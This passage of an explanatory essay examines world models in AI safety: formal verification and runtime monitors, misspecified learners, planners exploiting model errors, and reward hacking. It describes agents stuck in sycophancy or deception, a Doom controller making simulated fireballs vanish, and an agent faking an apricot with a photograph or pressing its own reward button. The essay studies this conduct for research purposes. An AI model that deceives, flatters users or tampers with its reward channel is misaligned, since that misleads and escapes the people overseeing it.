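Over 1,000 steps, this comes to 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99% if ε is one in 100,000. But any value for ε is a claim about how the model relates to the world, so it needs evidence from outside the proof. A designer relying on testing alone would need about 300,000 independent steps without an error, in conditions like those of actual use, to be 95% confident that ε is at most one in 100,000.

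Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, as with much human behaviour, the model should contain a set of possible behaviours and the verifier should check the system against all of them. This might have helped at Thule. If the model had allowed for strong echoes from unknown objects, the designers could not have proved that an alarm always meant missiles, and the failed proof would have been a warning. But somebody has to make the set wide enough, and if it is too wide, the verifier cannot prove that any useful system is safe.

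Their second reply is that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such an AI needs to be right only about the plan it carries out, whereas a verifier has to be right about every harmful effect that any approved output might have. Under the theorem of Richens and colleagues, a capable agent can also be wrong about rare events. The agent's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

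They also reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. This is their best answer, and it resembles Smith's reason for attempting proofs. Regulators and other outsiders can challenge an assumption once they can read it. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but doing so does not make them true.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend checks during use as well. If a monitor detects signs that the world model is wrong, a backup controller takes over. The backup must suit the setting, since simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Operators can also approve a system for a limited period and require a new check before it continues.

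Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds much of this work through a programme that Dalrymple originally directed. In early 2024, the programme set out to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify it. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that, because general AI had advanced faster than expected, the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its verification tools and would broaden the tools instead. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann puts the redirected funding at £18 million and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, also reports a shift in applications toward cybersecurity.

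Software is well suited to proof because engineers design computers to behave as a formal description requires. Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Ammann expects that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, most of what people must take on trust will be the specifications and assumptions. The thesis describes planned tools for auditing these and for comparing incoming observations with the model during use. The programme therefore directs human attention to roughly where Smith located the problem, but does not solve it.

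### Why a good match is not verification

Engineers usually distinguish verification, which checks that a program correctly implements a model, from validation, which checks that the model is accurate enough for its intended use. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, took "verify" literally, as showing that something is true, and denied that anyone can verify a model of a natural system. A proof in arithmetic can be complete because arithmetic is a closed system, in which the premises settle everything relevant. Natural systems are open, so modellers never know all the inputs, have to average over rock or air they have not measured, and need further assumptions to interpret their data.

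Successful predictions don't remove the problem, because a false model can fit the data, as with the undercounted deer. This can also happen when a model's errors cancel. Suppose a hydrologist's model doubles both the amount of rain that soaks into the ground and the ease with which water flows through the rock. The predicted water levels match the measurements in every well. But water moves twice as fast in the model as in the ground, so the model predicts that a pollutant will reach a village in 20 years when it will take 40. A pumping test would expose the error, because the water level would fall twice as far as the model predicts.

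Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model only to a degree, and that more varied observations confirm it more strongly. They also warn that the public will take "validated" to mean "true". Hardly any claim about nature could meet their standard for verification, so failing it is no reason to reject a model. Errors that cancel each other out are a more practical concern, because they can leave a model adequate for one purpose, such as predicting present water levels, but not for another, such as predicting when the pollutant will arrive.

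In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith use "model-land" to mean the imaginary place where a model is perfect, so the best option in the simulation is always the best option in reality. They describe two ways out. In weather-like problems, forecasters learn the outcome soon and often, so they can repeatedly compare their forecasts with observations they did not use to build the model. In climate-like problems, the outcome arrives once, much later, and under conditions unlike those on record, so the way out is expert judgement about how closely the model resembles the world. Thompson and Smith want that judgement to include an estimate of the probability of a "Big Surprise", an event that makes the model's forecast irrelevant.

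In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took the range containing the middle 90% of its models' long-term temperature projections and called it only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. Nobody can check that figure against repeated outcomes, so it depends on sound expert judgment. But a planner who allows for a one in three chance of landing outside the range will prepare differently from one who allows for one in ten.

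The people who assessed the alarm at Thule also used judgement from outside the model, since the radar system had no information about Khrushchev's travels. That judgement took time. Smith suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down, because neither a person nor a computer could reliably make such a decision in seconds.

### A confident learner with no true hypothesis

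An agent in regular use is often in the weather-like position, because it makes many predictions and soon sees the results. But learning from results does not guarantee that it will discover a fault in its model. Suppose a Bayesian agent believes that a coin comes up heads with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.6, and considers these equally likely at first. The coin is actually fair, so the agent's beliefs are misspecified. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 0.6 are

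(0.6 / 0.3)⁵⁰ × (0.4 / 0.7)⁵⁰ ≈ 794 to 1

The agent is now about 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds in favor of that hypothesis are about 10²⁹ to 1. More data have made the agent more confident because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other.

The hypothesis that wins in the long run is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. If q(y) is the true probability of outcome y, and p(y) is its probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is

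D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The fair coin's Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.020 from the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.087 from the 0.3 hypothesis. On average, each toss raises the log odds in favor of 0.6 by the difference, 0.067, which over 100 tosses multiplies the odds by about 794.

The agent's error can cost it money. If someone offers it a bet that wins 80p on heads and loses £1 on tails, it expects to gain 8p on average but loses 10p.

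A predictive check can reveal the misfit by comparing the data with what the favoured hypothesis predicts. In 100 tosses, a coin with a bias of 0.6 should give about 60 heads, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The agent saw 50, about 2 standard deviations too few. Such a coin would give 50 heads or fewer about 3% of the time, so the result is suspicious but not conclusive. In 1,000 tosses, the coin should give about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of about 15.5. The agent saw 500, about 6.5 standard deviations too few, which is far too large a gap to attribute to chance.

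The agent then needs better hypotheses. Its designer could add a third, under which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and give it the same initial probability as the others. After 100 tosses, the new hypothesis would be about as probable as the bias of 0.6, and after 1,000 it would be about 29 million times as probable. This works because the designer correctly guessed what kind of mistake the agent might be making.

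Even the broader hypothesis assumes that each toss is independent of the last. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, 100 tosses give exactly 50 heads, and the agent will conclude that the coin is fair. Counting heads would not reveal the error, although the agent could have predicted every toss after the first. Counting switches between heads and tails would reveal it, because there would be 99 where a fair coin gives about 50, a difference of 10 standard deviations. A designer therefore has to choose which kinds of misfit to test for.

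### What predictive checks miss

The designer also has to decide how large a discrepancy counts as a failed check. With a threshold of 2 standard deviations, even a perfect model fails about one check in 20, so a robot that runs 100 checks a day will raise about five false alarms daily. A threshold of 5 standard deviations would almost eliminate them, but the agent with the coin would then typically need about 600 tosses to notice its mistake. That delay is acceptable if the agent is only making small bets, but not if it could do serious damage in the meantime. As Smith pointed out, agents can learn from failed actions only if they can tolerate small mistakes.

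The most important limitation is that a check tests only situations that have occurred. Before the moon came into the radar's view, the warning system could have passed any number of checks. A long record without failures is still useful, but only for similar conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles safely, from which one might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is too strong, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. It would take about three million failure-free miles to rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues add that human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them, and the old record would no longer apply.

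A designer can also have the agent check whether its current observations resemble those its model was trained on. If they do not, the agent can slow down or ask for help before making a prediction. But the check can miss a new situation that looks familiar. The moon caused trouble at Thule because its echoes resembled something the system already recognised.

Agents also influence which situations they meet. A robot that wrongly believes a door is locked may never try it. If its predictions about other doors are all correct, its record will contain no errors. Such an agent has to test some beliefs on purpose, when the test is safe.

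### Can false beliefs make misbehaviour stable?

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines agents whose false beliefs survive because of how the agents behave. It uses Berk-Nash equilibrium, an idea from economics. An action is in equilibrium if it is the best action according to the beliefs that best fit the data the action itself produces, where "best fit" means the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. The paper also studies rationalizable actions, a larger set that includes actions an agent may keep switching between.

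Their first case is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Let p_S be the probability that an evaluator approves when the agent agrees with the user, and p_H the probability of approval when the agent honestly corrects the user. Xu and colleagues assume that the agent can represent these two probabilities only as θ and 1 − θ. If it thinks agreement is approved 60% of the time, it must think correction is approved 40% of the time. Its best estimate depends on how often it agrees, π_S:

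θ* = π_S p_S + (1 − π_S)(1 − p_H)

Suppose the true probabilities of approval are 60% for agreement and 80% for correction, so correction is the better policy. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, infers that correction would earn only 40%, and keeps agreeing. If it always corrects instead, it sees 80% approval, infers that agreement would earn 20%, and keeps correcting. An agent that starts out agreeing more than 75% of the time will come to prefer agreement.

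If the true figures are 20% and 40%, each policy makes the other look better, and the agent alternates between them. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only rationalizable action exactly when p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. An agent with correct beliefs would be honest whenever p_H exceeds p_S.

A predictive check helps the agent that always agrees only if the agent also tries correcting users, the action it thinks is worse. When it agrees, it predicts 60% approval and gets 60%, so its data fit its model. If it corrected users 20 times, it would expect approval about 8 times but typically get it 16 times, a difference of about 3.7 standard deviations.

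Their second case is deception. Deceiving yields 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the agent is caught, while honesty always yields 10, so deception is worthwhile only if the probability of being caught is below 0.45. Xu and colleagues assume that the agent's estimate of this probability must stay within a fixed interval. If the interval is entirely below 0.45, the agent will deceive however often it is caught, because its estimate can't rise above the interval. If the interval is entirely above 0.45, the agent will always be honest. If the interval includes values on both sides, honesty can be stable, but an honest agent never learns how likely it is to be caught, so an optimistic belief could still lead it to deceive.

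A predictive check would expose the error of the agent that always deceives. Suppose its estimate of the risk of being caught cannot exceed 0.1, and the true risk is 0.8. In ten attempts, it expects to be caught at most once, but is typically caught eight times. If the risk were 0.1, the chance of being caught eight or more times would be less than one in a million. The agent keeps deceiving because it cannot revise its beliefs, even though its own experience contradicts them. The agent that always agrees with users, by contrast, has no sign from its experience that anything is wrong.

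The theorems follow from their assumptions, but the broader claims do not. Xu and colleagues describe widely observed failures of language models as "structural necessities". They show that certain restricted beliefs can make misbehaviour stable, but not that language models have such beliefs or that every misspecified agent behaves badly. For example, an agent might represent the two approval rates separately but round each to the nearest 5%. If the true rates are 61% and 79%, its beliefs are misspecified, but it will still choose honesty once it has tried both actions often enough.

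Xu and colleagues also ran experiments with six language models. In the first, a model repeatedly had to either agree with or correct a user who held a false belief. The researchers prompted the model to maximise a satisfaction score and showed it its ten most recent results. The models mostly behaved as the theory predicts, correcting the user when only correction was usually rewarded, and switching between the two actions most often when neither was usually rewarded.

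An agent following a much simpler rule, repeating an action after a reward and switching after a failure, would produce a similar pattern, though. If each action is rewarded 20% of the time, the agent switches on 80% of steps, and if each is rewarded 80% of the time, it switches on 20%. The rule contains no beliefs about θ, so the experiment does not show that such beliefs caused the behaviour. The experiment also involved no training of the models, so it is indirect evidence about how training produces sycophancy.

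In the second experiment, the researchers wrote the restricted beliefs into the prompts. They told the overconfident agent that its risk of being caught was under 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It chose deception almost every time, even when it was certain to be caught. This shows that the models followed their instructions, but it is weak evidence that training produces beliefs that resist correction.

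If an agent's model is wrong, a policy could pass verification and still be catastrophic. Xu and colleagues criticise Dalrymple and colleagues for ignoring this danger, but Dalrymple and colleagues discuss model error at length and propose monitoring for it. The verifier's world model is also separate from the agent's beliefs, so a verifier that correctly puts the risk of being caught at 0.8 can reject a deceptive plan that the agent considers sensible.

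A stronger criticism is that verifying a fixed policy shows little about an agent that continues to learn. Xu and colleagues instead define an AI as safe if none of its rationalizable actions is unsafe, but this definition depends on the true probabilities of the environment. Applying it requires a model of those probabilities, which brings back the gap that Smith described.

Xu and colleagues recommend building agents that cannot believe deception is safe, so that their honesty doesn't depend on the true risk. Their honesty still depends on the payoffs. If the payoff is 100 for successful deception, −100 for failed deception and 10 for honesty, an agent that always puts the risk of failure at 0.9 or more will be honest. If the payoff for successful deception is more than 1,000, the same agent can prefer to deceive, because a one in ten chance of success then gives deception a higher expected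 payoff than honesty.

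## Planning without exploiting the model's errors

A model can pass its tests and still mislead a planner, because searching for the plan with the highest predicted value favours plans that the model overrates. The strength of this effect depends on how many plans the planner compares.

Suppose all of a robot's routes have a true value of 0, and the model's estimate for each route has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the robot takes the route with the highest estimate. The highest of 10 estimates is about 1.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimated value. Its example, which the forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options and an expected disappointment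 of 0.85.

The robot loses nothing here because every route is equally good, but it would lose if it chose an overrated route over a better one. Suppose it can also take a familiar corridor with a true value of 2, which the model estimates exactly. The chance that at least one other route looks better than the corridor is about 21% with 10 other routes and about 90% with 100, and with 1,000 it is practically certain. A faster computer that lets the robot compare more routes with the same model therefore makes its choice worse.

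The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options lie further apart, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction confirms, because a good option then wins more often on merit. It can also shrink because the options' errors are usually not independent. For example, all routes through one door share the model's error about that door, so a thousand routes may contain only a few dozen separate errors.

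The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler, and a similar article a year later, both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In its simplest form, this pulls each estimate toward the average of all options, and pulls harder if the estimate is noisier. If the options' true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate x has an error of standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

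m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose routes are worth 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The model estimates the corridor at 10, with a standard error of 1, and an unfamiliar route at 14, with a standard error of 6. Correcting for these errors gives 9.8 for the corridor and 9.2 for the unfamiliar route, so the robot should take the corridor. If the errors were all the same size, every estimate would move toward the average by the same proportion. The robot would still choose the unfamiliar route, but with a lower estimate of its value.

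### An agent trained inside a learned game

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration of an agent exploiting a learned model. It used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

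Their agent had three parts. One network compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. Another learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters chose the moves. An evolutionary algorithm tested many versions of the controller entirely inside the learned model and favoured those that survived longest. The researchers then had the resulting controller play the real game.

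In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting. It could also move in a way that made a fireball vanish after it had begun to form. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as playing the model instead of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. They also point out that the controller received the model's internal state as an input, which is like letting a player read the game's memory.

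To make exploitation harder, they added randomness to the model's predictions through a setting called temperature. The average scores were:

| Temperature | Inside the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives 210 steps on average, so the two controllers that looked almost perfect inside the model did no better than chance in the game. The controller trained at 1.15 survived longer in the game than in the model, because the real fireballs were more predictable than the simulated ones. It also beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820. At 1.30 the model was so difficult that the controller learned less.

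The result at the lowest temperature is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. At that setting the model failed to simulate the monsters firing, whatever the controller did, so almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case, because the search had to find the moves that made them vanish.

A designer could not have chosen the temperature from the scores inside the model, because the settings that scored highest there scored lowest in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by testing the controllers in the real game.

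### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from May, examines whether a good enough model could avoid exploitation altogether. Write J_T(π) for the discounted reward that policy π earns on average if states change according to the transition probabilities T. The paper calls two sets of probabilities, T and T′, exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

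J_T(π) > J_T(π′)  and  J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T describes the world and T′ is the model, then π is the better policy in the world but π′ looks better in the model. The floor plan with the missing wall is an example, because it ranks the blocked route above nine usable ones. The definition is broader than the usual sense of exploitation, since it also covers a model that reverses the ranking of two policies so bad that no planner would choose either.

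Under the main theorem, a pair of models is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset. The exceptions are pairs in which one model is trivial, so that every policy has the same value, and pairs that are equivalent, so that both models rank all policies in the same order. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy along with every policy that differs from it slightly. If that policy takes the lift with a probability of 0.6, for example, the set also includes policies that take it with probabilities of 0.59 and 0.61, and the same goes for all the robot's other choices.

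The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies whose value is within some small distance of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

The proof compares gradients, which measure how fast a policy's value changes as its probabilities change. Suppose that in the model, raising the probability of taking the lift by 0.1 adds 3 points, and raising the probability of cutting through the canteen by 0.1 adds 1 point. In the building, the same increases add 1 point for the lift and 3 for the canteen. If the robot shifts 0.1 of probability from the canteen to the lift, the model predicts a gain of 2 points, but the robot loses 2.

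Such a change exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. Reversals are absent only if the gradients point in the same direction throughout the open subset. The paper proves that the two models would then rank all policies the same way, making them equivalent, because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its probabilities, so a pattern that holds in one small region extends to all policies.

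The theorem therefore does not distinguish good models from bad ones. A model that is off by one part in a million on a single transition will usually be exploitable, as will one that is wrong about everything. The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but not that the reversal is large or that a planner is likely to find it. The optimizer's curse does concern likelihood, but only under assumptions about how the errors are distributed.

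### Models and rewards compared

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking by the same kind of reversal, but with two reward functions in one world instead of two models of it. They proved that it is just as hard to avoid on large sets of policies. On finite sets it can be avoided, because under mild conditions there is always a reward function that differs from the true one without reversing the order of any two policies, for example by treating two policies as equally good.

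The 2026 paper shows that models have no such guarantee. Its counterexample amounts to a robot that moves between a cold room and a hot one and earns a point for heating the cold room or cooling the hot one. Of three policies, one acts correctly in both rooms and earns a point at every step, one acts wrongly in both and earns nothing, and one always heats, so it earns points only in the cold room and ranks between the other two. This ranking is the same whatever the probabilities of moving between rooms, so all models are equivalent and a harmless but non-equivalent one cannot exist.

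But in this example no model can be exploited either, so the paper's statement that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets" is stronger than the example supports. A designer also doesn't need a model that ranks policies differently but harmlessly, because one that ranks them correctly is better. If the robot has ten routes whose true values all differ by at least 1, any model whose predictions are off by less than 0.5 will rank them correctly. This is harder to achieve with more routes, because the differences between their values usually get smaller.

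The paper also shows how to rewrite any case of model exploitation as reward hacking, but the reverse is not always possible. For example, if a robot's reward depends only on which button it presses, a wrong reward function can reverse the ranking of its policies, but a wrong model of its surroundings cannot.

### How far ahead a model can be trusted

Since some reversal is almost unavoidable, a designer needs to know how large it can be. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, limits the difference between a policy's value V in the world and its value V̂ in the model. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let γ be the discount factor, and suppose the model is right about rewards. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states in any situation. Then

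|V − V̂| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps and a policy can earn at most 100. The lemma's error bound is 99 for δ = 0.01, which is hardly informative, and 495 for δ = 0.05, almost five times that maximum.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to double counting. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a 5% chance of a permanent breakdown at each step. Once the modelled robot has broken down, it cannot break down again, but the usual proof adds another 5% at every step. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the probability on which the model and the world still agree, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound is

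|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

This gives 49.7 for δ = 0.01 and 83.2 for δ = 0.05. The bound can't be lowered without further assumptions, because the breakdown example reaches it exactly if the real robot never breaks down and earns 1 at every step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how designers train a model.

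A planner can lose up to twice the bound, because it may underrate the best policy and overrate the one it picks. The same was true of the driver choosing between two roads.

The May 2026 paper turns this bound into a safe horizon. It calls two models ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies and each favours its own choice by more than ε. This cannot happen as long as the effective horizon is at most

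H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For ε = 1, the largest reward available in a single step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 11 steps if δ is 0.01 and 101 steps if δ is 0.0001. Planning about ten times as far therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

Lobel and Parr's bound confirms the figure of 11. An effective horizon of 11 means γ is 10/11. With δ = 0.01, γ(1 − δ) is therefore 0.9, and the bound is 11 − 10 = 1.

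The guarantee covers less than its name suggests. Suppose the wrong policy scores 0.1 higher in the model, but the right one is really better by 1.5. With ε = 1, the gap in the model is too small to count as a reversal, but a planner that follows the model still loses 1.5. Here the doubled bound limits the loss to 2 out of a possible 11.

The theory assumes a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, so it does not directly cover a robot that sees through a camera. It also measures δ by the model's worst error anywhere. If a model is completely wrong about one door, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is 2 steps, even if the robot has no reason to go near that door. Showing by testing that δ is at most 0.01 would take about 300 error-free trials for every combination of state and action, even in the simplest case, where the model predicts a single outcome each time.

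In the paper's examples, which have three states and an effective horizon of 10, the bound is well above the largest actual reversal. For one pair of models, the largest reversal was 0.66 and the bound was 8.79. For another, the largest reversal was 4.35 and the bound was 8.52. A designer who plans beyond the safe horizon therefore loses the guarantee but may still get good results.

*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the simulation lemma that averages the model's error over the situations a policy leads to, so the faulty door matters only if the robot uses it. But the designer does not know where the robot will go until the planner has chosen a policy, and the planner tends to choose policies that lead to places where the model's errors make the reward look high.

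### Shorter plans and frequent replanning

Planning fewer steps ahead gives errors less time to build up. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 5-step prediction is entirely right about 95% of the time, and a 100-step prediction about 37%. According to the May 2026 paper, Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that a planner with little data should plan fewer steps ahead.

A short plan leaves out distant consequences, such as a lift that stops running in ten minutes, so designers often add a learned estimate of everything after the last planned step. The planner proposed in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) looks only three steps ahead and relies on such an estimate for the rest. Search can exploit errors in that estimate too. Spieler and Behnke cite evidence that TD-MPC2, one of the systems they build on, overestimates values.

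Their planner also works out a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and plans again from what it then observes. Engineers call this model predictive control. The wheel-counting robot's wheels slip by 2%, so if it gets an accurate position reading and replans after every metre, its error stays at about 2 cm.

Replanning takes a lot of computation. TD-MPC2's usual planner considers 512 three-step sequences in each of six rounds, using the model 9,216 times per action. Spieler and Behnke reduce this to 15 by starting from five sequences that a learned policy suggests and adjusting each once in the direction the model predicts will improve it. They report that this can outperform the larger search on 24 simulated control tasks.

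Replanning, like the marker in the corridor, does not correct the model. A robot whose floor plan omits a wall will drive up to the wall, replan, and find that the shortest route still leads through it. The robot needs to add the wall to its floor plan before replanning can help. Replanning also comes too late if the first action does irreversible damage.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A planner can avoid many errors if it can detect where its model is unreliable. One way is to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task from different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce.

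Suppose five models predict that a familiar corridor takes 20, 21, 20, 19 and 20 seconds, and that a route through an untried door takes 8, 25, 12, 30 and 10 seconds. The averages are 20 and 17, so a planner that uses only averages chooses the door. The standard deviations are about 0.6 and 8.8. A planner that adds each standard deviation to its average as a penalty gets 20.6 seconds for the corridor and 25.8 for the door, so it chooses the corridor.

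Penalizing uncertainty resembles the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse, but the penalty always counts against an uncertain option, while the correction would raise a low estimate if it was noisy. The May 2026 paper describes two stricter methods. Robust planning judges each policy by its worst result over a set of possible models, and MOReL, from 2020, treats a step into a highly uncertain region as a dead end.

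Ensembles take more computation to train and run than a single model, and they do not reveal errors that all their members share. If someone built a wall after the robot collected its data, all five models will predict a clear path and the penalty will be close to zero. The designer must also make the penalty large enough to stop the planner from exploiting the models' errors, but small enough that the robot still leaves the corridor.

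Another drawback of caution, described by Chen and colleagues, is that a cautious agent that collects its own data stays where its model is already good, so it learns little about the places where the model is weak. If a gust of wind or a bad sensor reading then pushes it into such a place, its model is of little use.

Chen and colleagues therefore train two policies for an agent that learns to imitate an expert. The main policy is penalised for uncertainty. The other, an explorer, gets a bonus for it, but only to the extent that the main policy could return toward the expert's behaviour. In an episode of 500 steps, the explorer acts for 150, in bursts of ten. Only the main policy is used after training. They report consistent gains on simulated movement, navigation and handling tasks. One weakness is that the method relies on the world model to judge whether the agent can recover, and the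 model is least reliable where it is uncertain.

### Repairing the model

A designer can also try to correct the model's errors instead of avoiding them. The usual way is to collect more data where the model is wrong, which may be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people to compare pairs of imagined sequences and say which is more realistic. Almost anyone can see that an object should not pass through a wall, even though few people could write down how a robot arm moves.

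Let ℓ(A) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to sequence A. The method treats the chance that a person prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

and adjusts the model so that it fits people's answers. If people keep rejecting a sequence in which a robot drives through a wall, training lowers the probability the model gives to it.

People comparing imagined trajectories have to be asked which is more realistic, rather than which is more successful. Suppose a robot reaches its goal in seven steps in one trajectory, while in another it takes only three because it cuts through a wall. Someone asked which trajectory was better might pick the second, and that answer would reinforce the model's error.

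RENEW starts more of its imagined sequences in situations where the members of an ensemble disagree. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, the original models predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly. After 1,600 comparisons, accuracy rose to 93.2% with evenly chosen starting points and to 97.2% with RENEW. In mazes of 20 by 20 cells, the corresponding figures were 87.9%, 93.2% and 94.9%. Learning a model from comparisons alone took about a million of them to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 directly observed transitions.

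These figures probably overstate how well the method works. In the experiments on learning from scratch, the answers came from a program with access to the true transitions, and real people would make mistakes. The results also measure prediction error and the ensemble's uncertainty, which don't show how much a planner would gain, because Lambert and colleagues found that better predictions do not reliably lead to better task performance. People can also correct only the errors they can see, so they would notice a robot driving through a wall but miss wheels that slip by 2%.

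### Learning to find diamonds in Minecraft

Despite the pessimistic theorems, agents can learn useful behaviour inside imperfect models. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to look for diamonds in the video game Minecraft. To reach diamonds, a player must gather wood, make progressively better tools and dig deep underground, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

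Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never played the real game during training. It first learned to predict the video and imitate the players, then improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside its own model. When tested in 1,000 real games of 60 minutes each, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent that started from a large vision-language model and only imitated the players made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

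The most relevant comparison is with Dreamer 4's own policy before it trained inside the model. That training consistently raised the policy's success rates in the real game and made it faster, so any harm from exploiting the model's errors was smaller than the benefit. This is compatible with the theorem, under which a model can rank some pairs of policies in the wrong order and still lead to a better policy.

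Dreamer 4 also shows that an agent can do well far outside the safe horizon. It used a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. For ε = 1, the formula would require δ to be at most about one in 110,000. Even if the designer tolerated reversals worth a tenth of the maximum reward, δ would have to be at most about one in 3,000. Dreamer 4's model is unlikely to be that accurate everywhere. People playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason, and the model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds.

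Several features of the training made exploitation harder. Imagined play always started from recorded situations, and a penalty kept the policy close to the one that imitated people. Jinke He and colleagues found a similar effect in MuZero, whose learned suggestions keep its search among actions that its model predicts fairly well. Hafner and colleagues also trained the agent to imitate recordings chosen because the players succeeded, but left them out when training the model's predictions because they would have made the model too optimistic about how often attempts succeed. Ha and Schmidhuber's model, by contrast, had learned only from random play, so any skilled policy would have taken it into unfamiliar situations.

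An earlier version of Dreamer learned while playing the real game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained this way on Minecraft discovered diamonds within 100 million steps, though this isn't directly comparable with a success rate per game. Live play has a clear advantage because when a policy exploits an error in the model, the next real game provides data on what actually happens, and the model can learn from it. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber had recommended alternating between real play and training in the model.

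Failed attempts only waste time in a game, but they can be dangerous on a physical robot, so Hafner and colleagues worked from recordings alone. A designer who has only recordings can keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but the agent will then miss any better plan far from that behaviour.

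## Deciding what the goal refers to

An agent with a perfect model can still do the wrong thing if its goal refers to the wrong part of what the model predicts, as when the robot spins its wheels on a patch of oil to move its counter. A designer can state a goal in terms of the reward signal the agent receives, its sensor readings, or the state of the world it infers from those readings. Designers usually want a result in the world, which is called an environmental goal.

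### The apricot and the photograph

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that should put one apricot on a plate. A camera points at the room, and a human observer presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. This works as long as the agent can get the reward only by putting a real apricot there. A more capable agent might make a fake apricot that fools the observer, take control of the button, change what it receives when someone presses the button, or take over the reward channel directly.

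Suppose the observer sees only the camera's picture. Placing the fruit succeeds with a probability of 0.9, because apricots sometimes roll off. A photograph held in front of the lens always shows an apricot on the plate. The agent can also press the button itself. If it has a complete model, it predicts these average results:

| Action | Reward signal | Camera shows an apricot | Apricot on the plate |
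|---|---|---|---|
| Place the fruit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hold up the photograph | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Press the button | 1 | 0 | 0 |

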